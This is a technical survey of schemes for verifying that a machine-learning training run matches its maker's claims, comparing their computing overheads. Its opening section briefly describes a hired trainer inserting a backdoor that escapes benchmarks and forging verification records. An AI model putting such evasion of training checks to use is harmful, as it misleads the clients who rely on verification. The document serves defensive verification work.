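# Measuring and comparing schemes that verify AI training

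## What training verification checks and how the main schemes work

Training verification checks that a machine-learning model came from the training run its maker describes. It is needed when one party pays for the training and another carries it out. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of an education start-up that wants to adapt a 70-billion-parameter language model to its own teaching material and hires a firm with enough processors to do it. The start-up supplies the data and instructions and gets back a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The file doesn't show how the firm produced them.

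A firm hired to train a model may have stopped early and billed for the full run. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists subtler ways to reduce computation: dropping part of each batch of data, reusing out-of-date updates, or computing in lower precision than agreed. The firm may also have altered the data or inserted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Benchmark tests of the finished model can miss a backdoor because they measure average performance, which a backdoor need not change. Su and colleagues built an attack of this sort that changed selected predictions while barely affecting benchmark scores. For this reason, there is interest in checking the training run itself.

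The trainer runs the training and makes claims about it, and the verifier checks those claims. Papers also call the trainer the "prover" or "provider", and the verifier the "auditor", "referee" or "committee member".

### Steps, checkpoints and commitments

A training run is a long series of steps. At each step the trainer takes a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number for how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones), works out how the loss would change with each weight, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. In the simplest version, stochastic gradient descent,

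$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \, \nabla \hat{L}(W_{t-1}; B_t),$$

where $W_t$ stands for the weights after step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $\hat{L}$ for the average loss over that batch, $\nabla \hat{L}$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Optimizers such as Adam also carry running averages of past gradients from one step to the next, and this optimizer state belongs to the input and output of a step just as the weights do. A verifier who has the weights and optimizer state before a step, the batch, the settings and the random seed can compute the result independently. Re-running part or all of the training in this way, to see whether it gives the claimed result, is replay.

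A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one training step, along with the optimizer's state where needed. The steps between two consecutive stored checkpoints form an interval. Checkpoints let a verifier replay one interval without replaying everything before it.

A dishonest trainer could also rewrite a checkpoint after learning which ones the verifier wants to see. Commitments make such changes detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any size into a 32-byte string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that produce the same string. Once a trainer publishes the hash of a checkpoint, it can't swap the checkpoint unnoticed. To commit to many checkpoints at once, the trainer arranges their hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each leaf is the hash of one checkpoint and each node above is the hash of its children. Publishing the root, the single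 hash at the top, commits the trainer to every checkpoint in the tree. With eight checkpoints, the trainer can show that the fifth belongs to a published root by providing that checkpoint and three other hashes, from which the verifier recomputes the root. A trainer can still commit to a false record, because a commitment only stops it from changing the record later.

### Why two honest runs disagree

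Replay would be straightforward if the same computation always gave the same bits. Computers, however, hold most real numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after every addition. The result can then depend on the order of the additions. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) has a compact example with $a = 10^{30}$, $b = -10^{30}$ and $c = 1$:

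$$(a+b)+c = 0+1 = 1, \qquad a+(b+c) = 10^{30}-10^{30} = 0.$$

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the representable numbers around $10^{30}$ are roughly $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ apart, so adding 1 to $-10^{30}$ leaves it unchanged. The numbers added in a training run rarely differ so much in size, so the same rounding typically makes their sums differ only in the last digits.

Training consists largely of matrix multiplications, and each entry of the product is a sum of many terms. A GPU splits this sum among units that work in parallel, then combines the partial results. How it splits and combines the sum depends on the number and size of those units, and on the routine that the software library selects for the chip and the shape of the matrices. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that two GPU designs are not guaranteed to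 use the same routine. Modern GPUs also contain units that multiply small blocks of matrices in a single operation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that software can chain these operations but cannot change the order of additions inside one of them. Even a single GPU can produce different results on repeated runs if a routine uses atomic additions, which add partial sums to the total in whatever order they arrive.

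Most machine-learning frameworks offer a deterministic mode that deals with the last problem by making a given machine repeat its own results. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes this from bitwise reproducibility, a stronger property that here means getting exactly the same bits on different hardware too. One way to achieve this is to use the same order of additions everywhere. *CertiSum* (2026) describes another, exact accumulation, in which the program adds the terms in a register wide enough to avoid intermediate rounding and rounds once at the end, so the order does not matter.

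Without such measures the differences build up, because each step starts from the previous step's weights. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software version, random seed, data order and deterministic settings. The weights still moved further apart as training went on. A verifier that requires matching hashes will therefore reject honest trainers, but allowing some difference gives dishonest trainers room to hide changes within the tolerance. The schemes differ largely in how they deal with this problem.

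### Six ways of checking a run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) allows some difference between the replayed and the claimed weights. It was meant for disputes over model ownership as well as for untrusted workers. The trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps, records which examples went into each batch, and keeps hashes of those examples together with the learning rate and other settings. The verifier first checks the initial weights, which must either pass a statistical test that they look like draws from the stated random distribution or come with an earlier proof of their origin. It then measures how far the weights moved over each interval and replays the $Q$ largest moves in every epoch (one pass through the data). An interval passes if the distance between the replayed and the claimed weights is at most a tolerance $\delta$, the largest difference that the verifier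 still attributes to rounding. The verifier picks the largest moves because honest updates tend to be small, so a forger's shortcut should appear as an unusually large one. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training, but Srivastava and colleagues cite several later papers that forged such records, helped by the tolerance that nondeterminism makes necessary.

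Srivastava and colleagues' own scheme removes the tolerance by logging rounding decisions. The trainer computes in higher precision than the client asked for, say 64 bits for a 32-bit model, and rounds the output of every layer. This usually removes the differences between GPUs, but occasionally a value lies almost exactly midway between two representable numbers, and different GPUs may round it in different directions. For example, adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32 bits and rounding the sum to 16 bits gives 23.390625 in one order of addition and 23.375 in another. The trainer therefore logs "down", "up" or "ignore" for each rounded value, recording a direction only when the value is close enough to a midpoint that another GPU might round it the other way. It also stores hashes of the weights at regular steps in a Merkle tree. The verifier repeats the whole run on its own GPU,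 follows the log where its own rounding would have gone the other way, and compares its tree's root with the trainer's. If the roots differ, the two parties use binary search on the tree to find two neighbouring checkpoints where they agree on the first but not the second. A judge with modest computing power can then check only the training between them. The scheme is called "optimistic" because the client trusts the model unless someone raises a challenge.

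In refereed delegation, the client gives the same job to two or more trainers. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to neural networks. Each trainer saves checkpoints at set steps and sends a hash of its final result. If the hashes agree, the client accepts the result. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power compares the trainers' lists of checkpoint hashes and finds the first mismatch. The trainers re-run the interval leading up to it with more closely spaced checkpoints, and the process repeats until a single step remains in dispute. That step is a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplications, and the trainers send hashes for every node, covering its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first node that differs. If the trainers disagree about the graph's structure or an input, the referee can settle the dispute from the client's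 specification and the trainers' earlier hash commitments. It has to recompute the operator only if they disagree about an output. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one trainer is honest. If all the trainers return the same wrong result, the client accepts it.

All this requires honest trainers to get identical bits, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps (reproducible operators). An entry of a matrix product is $C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} B_{kj}$. RepOps computes different entries in parallel and in any order, since they do not affect one another, but adds up the terms over $k$ in a fixed sequence on every GPU. The fixed sequence reduces parallelism and therefore speed somewhat, but the trainer doesn't have to store a rounding log or compute in higher precision. Arun and colleagues also object that nothing in the rounding-log method guarantees that errors stay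 within the extra digits. Their own method requires hardware that follows a common arithmetic standard, and the 2025 version covers 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU per trainer.

OVIG also uses tolerances, but applies them to gradients and chooses the intervals to check at random. Before the run, the client publishes the initial model, the data, the settings and an acceptance boundary. To set the boundary, someone does a short honest run, replays it on various GPUs, records the largest difference seen in each coordinate of the gradient, summarises these differences as percentiles and multiplies them by a safety factor. The trainer saves the weights and optimizer state at the end of every interval of $s$ steps and, after the run, posts a Merkle root of them on a blockchain. A public random number determines which intervals the verifiers replay, but only after the root is posted. A run of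 $N$ steps has $K = \lceil N/s \rceil$ intervals, of which they replay $\lceil \phi K \rceil$, where $\phi$ is the audit fraction. With 10,000 steps, intervals of 500 steps and an audit fraction of 0.1, they replay 2 of 20 intervals. Each member of a committee replays the chosen intervals from the committed starting points. It then computes the gradient on the same batch at both the weights it reached and the weights the trainer claimed, and checks that the differences stay under the boundary at every percentile. The committee decides by majority, and a trainer that fails on any interval loses its payment and part or all of a deposit.

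Su and colleagues compare gradients because clipping and scaling can mask a deviation before it reaches the weights. They use percentiles because a single distance can hide a large change in a few coordinates. They exclude deviations that have no visible effect on the gradients and attacks on the optimizer state. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) also relies on sampled replay but records more during training. For every update, the trainer adds a signed entry to a chain, including a compact fingerprint of the weights, and the system replays a random selection of updates.

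A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check training without replaying it. It is a cryptographic proof that a computation was correct, and it reveals nothing else about the private inputs. The trainer commits to the data and the weights, translates the training computation into algebraic equations over whole numbers, and produces a proof that the committed values satisfy them. The verifier checks the proof without seeing the data or the weights, and this takes far less work than the computation itself. These systems generally replace floating-point numbers with fixed-point or integer ones, which avoids rounding differences between GPUs but changes the model's own arithmetic, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

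Such proofs differ in what they establish. Garg and colleagues (2023) and Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024), whose system is called Kaizen, proved that a model resulted from running a given algorithm on a committed dataset. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only what loss the finished model attains on test sequences. The trainer commits to the final weights before the verifier picks the sequences, because a trainer that knew the sequences beforehand could tune the weights to them. The proof includes no backward pass or optimizer, so a model trained on undeclared data would pass if its loss fell within the accepted range. For the start-up in the opening example, this proof would show whether the model is good at a chosen task, but not whether the firm did the work as agreed.

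With attested hardware, the verifier trusts the processor's maker instead of the trainer. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a computation so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. When the environment starts, the hardware takes a measurement of the loaded software, essentially a hash, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. On the NVIDIA Blackwell systems in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the verifier receives one signed measurement from the CPU and another from the GPU. The trainer keeps these along with signed hashes of the data and the resulting weights. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurement with that of the agreed training program, without replaying any of the training. Older GPUs lack this protection. For them, *Towards TEE-Certified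 DP* (2026) proposes that a trusted CPU hold the model and optimizer state and apply the updates, while an ordinary GPU computes the gradients and the CPU recomputes a random sample of them.

### What there is to measure

Six quantities describe what a scheme requires and what it delivers. The first is computing time, usually expressed as overhead, which is the extra computing time for verification divided by the computing time of the baseline run. The baseline run is the same training job without verification, on stated hardware, software and number format. The second is the amount of data that the parties must store and send one another. The third is any effect on the trained model, for instance through fixed-point arithmetic or extra rounding. The fourth is how often the scheme's verdicts are wrong. The fifth is the time from a training step, or from the end of the run, to a decision that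 someone can rely on. The sixth is how the other five change as models and training runs get larger.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues published a list of goals that includes many of these criteria. Honest records should pass and forged ones fail, checking should take less computation than training, and the method should work for any kind of model, add little to the trainer's work and keep the record small. The list omits effect on the model, understandably, since their method only adds logging and leaves the training algorithm unchanged. It also omits time to verdict, which matters more to a client waiting to deploy a model than to a court deciding who owns one.

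In this literature, "accuracy" has two meanings. The accuracy of the trained model is how well it does its task, such as the share of test images it classifies correctly. The accuracy of the verdict is how often the verifier decides correctly, and it is described by two error rates. The false rejection rate is the share of honest training that the verifier rejects, and the miss rate is the share of dishonest training that it accepts. Both rates can be measured over single intervals or whole runs, which give different figures for the same scheme. A scheme can do well on one kind of accuracy and poorly on the other. Proof-of-Learning leaves the model as accurate as it would have been without verification, but it can accept a forged record. With a sound proof of fixed-point training, the verifier almost never accepts a false claim, but the certified model may perform worse than its floating-point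 counterpart.

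## Computing time: who pays, and compared with what

Published overheads for training verification range from about 3% to several thousand percent. Some of that spread comes from differences between the schemes, and the rest comes from whose computing time each figure includes and which unverified run is used as the baseline.

### The cost formula

For schemes based on replay, the total cost relative to the baseline run is

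$$\frac{C_{\text{total}}}{C_{\text{base}}} = 1 + a + n\,\phi\,r + \frac{F}{C_{\text{base}}}.$$

The 1 stands for the baseline run. The trainer's slowdown, $a$, is the fraction by which the scheme increases the computing time of the trainer's own run, for example through slower arithmetic, logging, hashing or encryption. If a run takes 1,000 GPU-hours without verification and 1,100 with it, $a$ is 0.1.

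The product $n\phi r$ is the verifiers' work. Each of $n$ verifiers replays a share $\phi$ of the intervals, and $r$ is the computing time for replaying one step divided by the computing time for one baseline step. If a verifier has to use the same slow arithmetic as the trainer, $r$ is above 1. Loading a checkpoint and checking its hash before each interval also raises $r$, and raises it more when intervals are short.

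$F$ is the computing time that doesn't depend on the length of the run, such as the time spent calibrating a tolerance or setting up an attested machine. It may be negligible for a run of several months but make up most of the verification time for a short fine-tuning job.

Suppose the baseline run takes 1,000 GPU-hours, verification slows the trainer by 10%, three verifiers each replay a fifth of the run at 1.2 times the baseline GPU time per step, and setup takes 30 GPU-hours. The total is $1 + 0.1 + 3 \times 0.2 \times 1.2 + 0.03 = 1.85$ times the baseline, an overhead of 85%. The verifiers account for 72 percentage points of that overhead, the trainer for 10, and setup for 3.

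The trainer's computing time, the verifiers' computing time and the total matter for different reasons. Extra time for the trainer delays the model and occupies the trainer's cluster for longer. Verifiers can often work in parallel on other, perhaps cheaper, machines, and someone else may pay for them. The total matters to a client who ends up paying for everything. A paper that reports only one of these figures can make a scheme seem to need little computing by leaving out the party that does most of it. Adding the figures also requires a common unit, because an old GPU does less work in an hour than a new one. Time on mixed hardware therefore has to be converted into money or into hours on one reference GPU.

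The formula also covers the other schemes with small changes. In refereed delegation, a second trainer acts as a verifier that replays everything, so $\phi = 1$. With attested hardware, nobody replays anything, so the middle term is zero. With a zero-knowledge proof, the proving time counts toward $a$ and outweighs everything else. If verifiers act only when someone raises a challenge, their term is multiplied by the probability of a challenge.

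### Rounding logs: two shares and an unclear baseline

Srivastava and colleagues timed one training step of their rounding-log scheme on the image classifier ResNet-50 and the language model GPT-2. The times include the Merkle tree operations, with a checkpoint every five steps. The last row is the sum of the trainer's and the auditor's times, divided by the original time.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
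|---|---|---|
| Original, without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor (verifier) | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Trainer plus auditor, relative to original | 2.46× | 3.06× |

The trainer's slowdown is 17% for ResNet-50 and 38% for GPT-2. The auditor repeats the whole run, so $\phi = 1$, and $r$ is 1.29 for ResNet-50 and 1.69 for GPT-2. An audited run therefore takes about 2.5 to 3 times as much computing time as an unaudited one, and the auditor accounts for most of the extra time. Since the scheme is optimistic, most runs may never be audited. If clients had one run in ten audited, the expected computing time for GPT-2 would be $1 + 0.375 + 0.1 \times 1.69 = 1.54$ times the original.

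The auditor takes longer than the trainer because it must read the log and compare each logged value with its own, even though it needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step. Rounding to fewer bits reduced corrections, and at 27 bits the auditor needed none, but Srivastava and colleagues found that this rounding also slowed the trainer.

Srivastava and colleagues state neither the precision of the "original" run nor the GPU. Their scheme trains in 64-bit arithmetic when the client wants a 32-bit model. They label the original row as lacking rounding and disk access, which suggests that nothing else changed and that the run already used 64 bits. They also list the latency of higher precision as a separate limitation. If this reading is right, the 17% and 38% include the time for rounding and logging but not the extra time for 64-bit arithmetic.

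The baseline also seems slow. The GPT-2 job used batches of 8 sequences of 64 tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a step for this 117-million-parameter model takes about $3.6 \times 10^{11}$ operations. The GPUs in these experiments can do over $10^{13}$ 32-bit operations a second at their peak, so even at a tenth of that rate the step should take about a third of a second, but the reported time is 8 seconds. Double-precision arithmetic could account for part of the difference, because these GPUs have few 64-bit units, and Srivastava and colleagues describe their code as an unoptimised prototype. They advise readers to look at the relative increase rather than the absolute times, but a slow baseline makes the relative increase smaller. If an ordinary 32-bit step took one second, the trainer's 11 seconds would be 11 times as long.

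### RepOps: how the model, the GPU and the number format change the answer

Arun and colleagues clearly state their baseline, which is PyTorch using NVIDIA's own optimised routines. They compared it with RepOps, their library of reproducible operators, running both in 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU. They tried batch sizes from 2 to 8 and reported the worst result for each model. The last column below adds a second trainer, who does the same slowed-down work, so its values are $2(1+a)$.

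| Job | GPU | Slowdown per trainer | Total with two trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), training | T4, 16 GB | 258% | 7.2× |
| DistilBERT, training | A100, 40 GB | 312% | 8.2× |
| Llama-1B, training | T4, 16 GB | 374% | 9.5× |
| Llama-1B, training | A100, 40 GB | 67% | 3.3× |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning with LoRA | A100, 80 GB | 126% | 4.5× |

LoRA fine-tuning trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Arun and colleagues used it for the 8-billion-parameter model because full training in 32 bits did not fit in their GPUs' memory.

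The same library slows training by 67% to 374%, partly because matrix sizes differ. RepOps works in parallel only across matrix entries, and a small matrix has too few entries to use a large GPU fully. Multiplying matrices 256 wide took about 200% longer than with the standard routine. For large matrices, the extra time settled at about 35% on a T4 and 60 to 70% on an RTX 3090. Elsewhere in the paper, Arun and colleagues give less than 30% and 30 to 60%, respectively, for matrices wider than 1,024. DistilBERT also relies on several operators that they had not tried to optimise.

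A benchmark of one operation is a poor guide to the overhead of a whole training run. On the T4 GPU, large matrix multiplications took only 35% longer, but training Llama-1B took 374% longer. Most of the extra time must therefore come from something else, and Arun and colleagues point to the T4's smaller memory and lower memory bandwidth.

Disputes add little to these totals. If the trainers keep 20 checkpoints at every level of the search, they re-run $1/20 + 1/20^2 + \dots = 1/19$ of the job, or about 5%. With 100 checkpoints, they re-run about 1%. The trainers also have to hash their checkpoints. On a computer with an Apple M3 chip, hashing one checkpoint, including the state of the Adam optimizer, took about 2.5 seconds for Llama-1B and 15 seconds for Llama-8B. This adds a trivial amount of time if done twenty times per run, but a lot if done after every step.

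The choice of a 32-bit baseline matters more. Most large models are trained in mixed precision, where the GPU multiplies matrices in 16-bit numbers and keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates. This is faster because 16-bit numbers take half the memory and recent GPUs have special units for multiplying 16-bit matrices. On an A100, the peak rate of these units is 16 times that of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, though whole training runs gain far less.

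If a new baseline is $m$ times faster than the old one, an overhead of $o$ becomes

$$o' = m(1+o) - 1.$$

Arun and colleagues did not time a mixed-precision run, so $m$ is unknown for their jobs. If $m$ were 3, the slowdown for Llama-1B on the A100 would rise from 67% to about 400%, and the total computing time with two trainers would rise from 3.3 to 10 times the baseline. Their statement that refereed delegation takes less than ten times the computing time of the program itself would then be false even for their best result.

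They answer that fixing the order of additions works in any precision, so a reproducible run could also switch to 16 bits. This is a reasonable hope, but the 2025 version of RepOps supports only 32 bits, because fewer GPUs follow the common standard for 16-bit arithmetic. Software also cannot control the order of additions inside the fast matrix units. A library that must produce the same bits on different GPU designs can therefore use these units only if the designs happen to give the same results. Without the units, training would lose much of the speed that makes 16 bits attractive.

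Arun and colleagues also compare their 1.6-fold slowdown for Llama-1B with the 1.2- to 1.4-fold slowdown that Srivastava and colleagues report for GPT-2. Both figures measure the trainer's computing time. But the first is for a billion-parameter model on an A100, measured against tuned 32-bit code, while the second is for a much smaller model, measured against a run of unstated and probably higher precision. The two numbers therefore don't show which method is faster. Finding out would require timing the same job on the same GPU with each method and with neither.

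### Sampled replay: what the 14.3% includes

OVIG, the scheme in which a committee replays randomly chosen intervals, reduces the verifiers' work by keeping $\phi$ small. Su and colleagues took timings on an RTX 4090 and used them to model a run of one million steps with a five-member committee. The run fine-tunes 24.9 million parameters of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, with plain stochastic gradient descent. The table gives the total computing time relative to unverified training.

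| Audit fraction | 1-step intervals | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.209× | 1.100× | 1.042× | 1.035× | 1.031× |
| 5% | 16.469× | 1.289× | 1.167× | 1.151× | 1.143× |
| 10% | 26.795× | 1.526× | 1.322× | 1.297× | 1.284× |
| 15% | 37.121× | 1.764× | 1.478× | 1.442× | 1.424× |

The headline overhead of 14.3% applies to an audit fraction of 5% and intervals of 2,000 steps. With the same audit fraction and single-step intervals, the total is more than 16 times the baseline.

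These figures fit the cost formula well. Su and colleagues also report the committee's hours for every combination, and comparing these hours with the totals gives a baseline of about 32.6 hours, or 0.117 seconds per step. Writing $s$ for the number of steps in an interval, and assuming that the reported hours add up the work of all five members, one gets

$$a \approx \frac{5.14}{s}, \qquad r \approx 0.54 + \frac{40.8}{s},$$

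which reproduces all twenty entries to within about 0.1%. The first expression is the trainer's cost of committing to checkpoints. Each commitment takes about as long as five training steps, or 0.6 seconds. With a commitment after every step, the trainer's work is six times the baseline before any verifier starts. With one every 2,000 steps, it rises by only 0.26%.

The 40.8 in the second expression is the fixed work for each interval that a committee member opens, equal to about 41 training steps or 4.8 seconds. The member loads the checkpoints, checks them against the Merkle root, rebuilds the inputs and compares gradients at the end. Su and colleagues shortened the comparison by sampling gradient coordinates. Computing percentiles over all 24.9 million coordinates took 7.3 seconds per check, while a random sample of 200,000 took 0.035 seconds. The fixed work is a very small part of checking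 a 2,000-step interval, so nearly all of the headline overhead is replay by the committee.

The 0.54 is harder to explain, because it means that a committee member replays a step in about half the time the step takes in the baseline run. If replay and training ran at the same speed, five members replaying 5% of a 32.6-hour run would need $5 \times 0.05 \times 32.6 \approx 8.2$ hours, but the table of overheads lists 4.58 hours. Su and colleagues give no reason for the difference. Faster hardware can't explain it, since all the timings come from the same type of GPU.

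A second table in the paper, which lists committee costs in dollars, does not match the 4.58 hours either. For one-step intervals, where replay is a tiny part of the work, the two tables are consistent if a GPU-hour rents for about \$0.70. At that price, the \$6.20 listed for 2,000-step intervals and a 5% audit would pay for about 9 hours, close to what one would expect if replay were slightly slower than training. Nine hours of committee work would raise the overhead to about 28%, twice the headline figure. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, 14% to 28% is a fairer summary for this setting than 14.3% alone.

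Both figures exclude calibration, which Su and colleagues treat as a one-time overhead. They suggest an honest run of about five intervals, replayed on each type of GPU. With 2,000-step intervals and the ten GPU types in their experiments, that makes 10,000 training steps and 100,000 replayed steps. If all steps take the same amount of computing, this is 11% of a million-step run, nearly as much as the headline overhead. Several jobs with similar settings can share one calibration. A client with a single fine-tuning job of 10,000 steps would need eleven times as much computing for calibration as for the job itself.

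The trainer's share is also low because of the job chosen. Every step runs data through a 4-billion-parameter model, but the trainer commits to only 24.9 million weights and, with plain gradient descent, has no optimizer state. Full fine-tuning with Adam would require hashing several hundred times as much data at each checkpoint, but the training step would not slow down by the same factor. Better hashing code might offset some of the extra hashing time, since Arun and colleagues hashed a billion-parameter model with its Adam state in 2.5 seconds.

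Su and colleagues estimate that rounding logs would add 4.75 times as much computing overhead as OVIG in the same setting. They calculated this figure rather than timing both systems. The two schemes also check different amounts of the training run. An auditor with a rounding log normally repeats the entire run, whereas the OVIG committee replays a twentieth of it and can miss cheating in the rest.

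### Attested GPUs: the cost of encrypted traffic

With attested hardware, the trainer bears all the recurring overhead in computing time. Computation inside the GPU runs at almost full speed, but the processors must encrypt data travelling between them, because someone with access to the machine could read or alter it on the way. How much this slows training depends on how often the GPUs exchange data, how much they send each time, and how fast the hardware encrypts it. Two studies of training on several GPUs report very different figures for the slowdown.

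Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied data parallelism, where every GPU holds a full copy of the model, processes its own part of the batch and averages its gradients with the others. On four GPUs, protection made a training step take 3.3 times as long for ResNet-50 and about 42 times as long for the two largest GPT-2 models. The reported average over six models, 8.68 times, is consistent with a geometric mean but not an arithmetic one, because the two GPT-2 models alone would bring an arithmetic mean to about 14.

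The slowdown comes mainly from the number of separate transfers. The GPUs average their gradients in a ring, each passing a piece to its neighbour. With $g$ GPUs, it takes $g-1$ rounds to add up the pieces and another $g-1$ to distribute the sums. In each round, a GPU encrypts and authenticates what it sends, then decrypts and checks what it receives. Lee and colleagues count $4(g-1)$ such operations per exchange. Training software splits the gradients into chunks and starts an exchange as soon as each chunk is ready, so communication normally overlaps with the rest of the computation. On four GPUs, ResNet-50 needed 5 exchanges per step, or 60 operations, and the largest GPT-2 needed 142 exchanges, or 1,704 operations.

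The slowdown also depends on batch size. The gradients are as large as the model no matter how many examples the GPU has processed, so with a bigger batch the GPU does more useful work per exchange. Lee and colleagues could fit only one example per GPU for the large GPT-2 models, compared with 1,024 images for ResNet-50. A trainer would normally avoid such a small batch, for instance by adding up gradients over several batches before exchanging them, so the 42-fold slowdown is close to a worst case.

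When Lee and colleagues raised the chunk size for the largest GPT-2 from about 44 to 430 megabytes, the number of transfers fell from 145 to 9 and the time spent on encryption fell by 90%. They report that training on four GPUs then took 3.03 times as long as without protection. But they also report that the change made the protected run 7.3 times faster, which would reduce a 41.6-fold slowdown only to 5.7-fold, so the 3.03 figure is uncertain. They also tried splitting the model's weights between two GPUs instead of giving each a full copy. This needed only five exchanges per step, and protection added 21% to the training time.

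These results come from an emulation, because NVIDIA had not released drivers for protected training on several GPUs. Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption routines and ran them on ordinary GPUs. When they checked the routines against a real protected H100, the times agreed to within about 16% for image models and differed by an average of 1.3% for language models. But that test used a single GPU, so it did not cover traffic between GPUs, which causes nearly all of the slowdown in the main results.

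*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* has measurements from real hardware, made by the vendor Confidential.ai on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. Confidential computing slowed training in bf16, a 16-bit format, by 10 to 13%. The tests used in-house models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters, far larger than GPT-2. The company attributes the entire slowdown to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. Encryption reduced the speed of direct copies between GPUs by 11 to 18%. For exchanges in which the GPUs sum their data, the reported loss is 10%, but the listed speeds of 185 and 156 gigabytes per second imply a loss of 16%.

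The baseline here is more demanding than the one for RepOps, because the unprotected run already uses fast 16-bit arithmetic. The comparison is also well controlled, because the company ran the same job on the same machine and disks and changed only the protection. An early run without these precautions showed a 16% overhead for a workload whose actual overhead was 2%, because previous programs had left the GPU in a bad state.

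For a single Blackwell machine, the 10 to 13% is the better guide because it comes from the encryption a trainer would use. The overhead will still vary with how the trainer divides the work. If every layer is split across GPUs, they have to exchange results in every layer, and all of that traffic needs encryption. Giving each GPU a block of consecutive layers requires much less communication. When the company ran finished models instead of training them, this second arrangement added almost no overhead.

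Two other delays could matter for some jobs. Data moves between the CPU and a protected GPU at least 15 times more slowly than usual. This hardly affects text, but in Lee and colleagues' tests on two GPUs, encrypting large batches of images on the CPU took 6 to 9% of the running time. Starting an operation on a protected GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer, or about 31 microseconds longer in an eight-GPU group. Large operations hide that delay, but it might slow a small model that launches thousands of short ones.

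*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* leaves out the time for attestation and for starting the protected machine, so the formula's fixed term is still missing for attested hardware. The paper also leaves out traffic between machines, which any run on more than eight of these GPUs would need. Lee and colleagues expect CPU encryption to become the main bottleneck in such runs, because data sent between machines has to pass through the CPU's protected environment.

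## The cost of cryptographic proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier can check training in seconds or less, but the trainer has to spend far more computing time on the proof than on the training.

### Why proving takes longer than training

Proof systems work in a finite field, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$, with sums and products that wrap around at $p$. The usual first step is to write the computation as an arithmetic circuit, a network of simple operations such as addition and multiplication in the field (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*). Most systems therefore use fixed-point or integer numbers. The prime is often very large. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a field with about $2^{254}$ elements, so a number that takes 2 bytes in a 16-bit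 format takes 32 bytes in the proof, and the GPU has to build each multiplication out of many smaller ones.

Matrix multiplication, which dominates ordinary training, is comparatively cheap to prove. Suppose the trainer claims that $C = AB$. Both parties treat each matrix as a polynomial that takes the matrix's entries as its values at points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The claim then becomes

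$$\tilde C(u,v) = \sum_{w} \tilde A(u,w)\,\tilde B(w,v),$$

where $u$ stands for a row, $v$ for a column, and the sum runs over the dimension that $A$ and $B$ share. The verifier picks $u$ and $v$ at random from the whole field, and a procedure called sumcheck reduces the sum to a single value of each polynomial. In a field this large, two different polynomials of low degree almost never agree at a random point, so a wrong product almost certainly fails. The trainer's extra work grows with the number of entries in the matrices, which is much smaller than the number of multiplications in the product.

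Non-linear functions have no such shortcut. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has no short formula in terms of addition and multiplication. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) has the trainer supply the absolute value $|z|$ of every input $z$ and a sign bit $s$, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The proof must show that $z = |z|(2s-1)$ and that the output is $|z|s$. For an input of −3, the trainer supplies 3 and 0, and the formulas give −3 for the input and 0 for the output.

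Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, needs exponentials. To prove these, the trainer typically uses a lookup argument, which shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. A table of all possible inputs would be far too large, so Liao and colleagues split each input into five digits, look up each digit in a table of 65,536 entries, and multiply the five results. Each attention head needs an exponential for every pair of tokens, so a layer with 32 heads needs 8.4 million exponentials for 512 tokens. When Liang and colleagues timed the operations in their loss proofs, softmax took 56 to 64% of the proving time, and the matrix products outside attention took about a tenth.

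The trainer also has to commit to intermediate values, such as the activations and gradients on either side of each ReLU. An ordinary hash would fix the values, but the trainer needs to prove statements about them without revealing them. Many systems therefore use commitments based on elliptic curves, which take much more computation per value than hashing. For OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, Liao and colleagues' system took 554 seconds to commit to the values from one training step and 249 seconds to produce the proof.

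### What to measure and who pays

Prover time is the computing time that the trainer spends on a proof. It should include the time spent computing commitments, though many papers list this separately. Prover memory is the most memory the trainer needs at any moment, and it determines what hardware the trainer must buy or rent. Liao and colleagues report a "total memory usage" of 2,573 to 3,920 GB, but this is the sum of the memory used for each layer in turn. The peak stayed below the 80 GB of a single A100 GPU.

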